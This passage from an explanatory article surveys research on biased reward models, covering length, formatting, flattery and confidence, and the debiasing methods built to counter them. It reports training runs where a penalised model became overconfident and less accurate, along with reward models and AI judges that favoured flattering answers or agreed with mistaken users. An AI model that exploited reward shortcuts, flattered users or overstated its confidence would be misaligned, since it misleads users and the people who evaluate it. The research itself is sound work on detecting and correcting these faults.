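Human judgement of individual cases (level 3) can show how much a feature should count. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three human judgements on each of 100 edited pairs per feature. Reward models' preferences differed from the majority judgement in 39.4% of cases.

Their remedy was to add training comparisons in which a language model had rewritten the rejected answer to exaggerate one feature, and the originally preferred answer was marked as better than the rewrite. Average disagreement fell to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists, and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The new comparisons always counted the feature against an answer, but the original models had favoured lists about as much as people did, and flattery somewhat less. This overcorrection was found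 by comparing the models with human judgements, which the remedy did not use.

At Level 4, you can avoid naming the spurious features. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) paired questions with answers to other questions. If only one answer in a comparison belongs to the question, it wins. If neither does, the comparison is a tie, which makes the two answers an invariant pair. For example, if the question is about tax, a long, well-formatted answer about cooking should score no higher than a short one about chess.

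They started from 700,000 comparisons. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models pick the better answer, rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, although accuracy on reasoning questions fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. They also trained language models using each reward model and compared the language models' answers with GPT-4's. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 33.5% to 52.5%, while the average answer shrank from 2,416 characters to 1,723. *ODIN* scored 48.3% in the same test.

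Mismatching works for features that an answer keeps whatever the question, such as length or bold type, but agreement with the user depends on what the user said. An answer that endorses a user's mistaken view of vaccines no longer expresses agreement when it is paired with a question about tax, so the tie gives little direct information about flattery.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) combined such ties with knowledge of the core features. Its method, Crome, asks a language model which qualities matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and has it rewrite answers to be better or worse in one of those qualities. With one base model, accuracy on RewardBench was 81.2% for an ordinary reward model, 82.5% for the *RRM* method and 87.8% for Crome. In another test, each reward model chose the best of 32 answers to the same question. GPT-4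 preferred Crome's choice in 44.8% of cases and the ordinary model's in 21.9%, and the rest were ties.

Crome needs no knowledge of the spurious features, as Srivastava and colleagues state, but it does need a language model that can identify the core ones. If that model treats a confident tone as part of quality, Crome will train the reward model to favour that tone. The GPT-4 judge may also share some of the biases under test.

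### Features that nobody has named

A level 5 method assumes that biases are easier to learn than quality. *ODIN* describes an earlier method of this kind, in which a small reward model learns the biases and a larger one learns the true reward. Like Just Train Twice, *RRM* uses an ordinary reward model's mistakes, but only to choose which mismatched pairs to keep. It keeps those where the model's predicted probability is off by at least 0.2. The mismatch determines the correct labels for these pairs, so the method depends less on which shortcut the ordinary model learned.

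At level 6, developers have only the comparisons, and Liu and colleagues show that these aren't always enough to tell whether a feature such as length influenced the choices. If length and quality are perfectly correlated, a model in which only quality matters fits the comparisons exactly as well as one in which both matter. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025), an ordinary reward model had a worst-case accuracy of 47% in a test with flattery, slightly below the 49% for random scores.

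Automatic searches can suggest what to look for. Ravuru and Srivastava ran UNMASK, their search for suspicious text patterns, on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the test. With no patterns specified in advance, it identified length and formatting as the dominant patterns in one part of the data. In the safety questions, apologetic refusals were the strongest pattern. But a refusal is often the right answer to a dangerous request, so a person must still decide whether the pattern is spurious. In another part, none of 95 candidate patterns passed, which could mean that that part had no suspicious patterns or that the search couldn't express them.

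### Why bird photographs are easier

Extra length sometimes makes an answer better, whereas the background never changes a bird's species. A proof needs its steps, but a question about the capital of France needs only a one-word answer. Length is therefore a partly relevant feature, like the word "not" in sentence pairs.

There is also not always a clear standard for what people want. In the tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, the majority preferred the more flattering answer in about half the pairs. A developer who treats all flattery as a fault is overruling many of those choices. That may be right, but we can't tell from the data.

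The list of spurious features is also open-ended. Fein and colleagues found that scores depended on how typical an answer was of particular language models' writing. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 in magnitude for individual language models. Few people would have thought to record this feature. Yet according to *BiasReducer* (2026), existing methods for editing a finished reward model apply a fixed correction to a bias specified in advance. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes one such method, which adjusts the neurons that track a predefined list of features.

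### When a correction moves the problem

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested whether correcting one feature leaves others in place. They trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, against a leading reward model, with and without a length penalty, and repeated each run four times. The table compares the runs without a penalty to those with the strongest penalty.

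| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well its confidence separated right answers from wrong (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended but made the model more confident and less accurate on open-ended questions. Without the penalty, both confidence and accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the change. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the harm. A measure of flattery did not change significantly.

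A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of length and confidence, and both features vary across the starting model's answers according to a joint normal distribution. Training then shifts their averages by

Σg/β,

where g holds the two weights in the score and Σ holds the features' variances and covariance. Let the variances and β be 1, and let the covariance be −0.5, because longer answers contain more hedging. With weights of 1 for length and 0.6 for confidence, confidence shifts by −0.5 × 1 + 1 × 0.6 = 0.1. If the developer removes length from the score, confidence shifts by 0.6. Its weight hasn't changed, but the reward for length no longer holds it back.

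With a covariance of zero, confidence would shift by 0.6 both before and after the correction. The result therefore depends on the starting model's habits, which a fixed set of test answers may not reflect. Lamparth and colleagues prove this more generally by constructing four starting models for the same reward model, correction and test data. For the first, the correction improves the answers without shifting another spurious feature. For the second, it improves the answers but also shifts another spurious feature. For the third, it shifts another feature without improving the answers, and for the fourth, it overcorrects and makes the answers worse. Every score computed on the fixed test data is identical in all four cases, even if the tester knows the true quality of each answer.

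Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases. None reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere. For example, one published correction reduced the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037 across all answers. But among answers to the same question, four of the five reward models now favoured shorter ones, and three of those four had a stronger length bias than before the correction. In five of the 30 works, true quality fell in at least one setting, although two of those cases emerged only when Lamparth and colleagues repeated the tests.

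The survey doesn't show that all these corrections failed, since twelve of the other 25 works reported better answers after training. But those twelve didn't check enough other features to rule out side effects. The experiment with the length penalty used one small language model and one reward model, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how often.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing each correction on answers that the language model writes after it is trained to maximize the corrected score, or on the highest-scoring answers out of many. Developers should use at least two different starting models and track length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness. These tests can detect shifts only among the features that developers measure.

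### Would better data or stronger judges be enough?

One reply is that these biases come from poor comparisons and will disappear as developers curate their data. Some evidence supports this. Fein and colleagues compared an older reward model with four newer ones, using questions that each model answered correctly when the user suggested no answer. The table shows how often each model sided with a user who did suggest one.

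| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 24% | 96% |

The ideal figures are 0% and 100%. The newer models did better, but even the best sided with a wrong user about a quarter of the time.

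Curating training data to remove a preference for length can also overcorrect. For mathematics questions, Fein and colleagues compared wrong answers averaging 184 words with correct ones averaging either 171 or 477 words. The older model did better when the correct answer was long. Several newer models trained on such curated data did worse in that case, because they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

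A simple correction helps with some of these biases. Fein and colleagues averaged the difference in a reward model's activations between long and short versions of correct answers, then removed that direction from the activations, much as P-ClArC does for images. Among answers to the same question, this reduced the average absolute correlation between length and score from 0.10 to 0.04. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The same approach did not work for flattery, because reducing agreement with wrong users also reduced agreement with right ones or had other drawbacks.

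Other recent results are similarly mixed. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports a reward model whose average score barely changes with the length of mathematics answers. But *SteerRM* (2026) notes that many reward models perform close to random on a test that sets style against content.

Making AI judges more capable may not be enough to stop them from being biased by style. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested three leading models of early 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and found that they preferred the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Current models are much more capable and may judge better. But AI judges are also trained partly on human preferences, so they may repeat the faults they are supposed to correct.

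For questions with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and coding, developers can avoid much of the problem by replacing the reward model with known correct answers, as Liu and colleagues suggest. For open-ended questions, developers can keep collecting comparisons of the current model's answers and retrain the reward model on them, so that new habits appear in the data soon after the language model acquires them. *ODIN* warns that collecting comparisons repeatedly is expensive and works only if the people comparing the answers are not misled by the same features.
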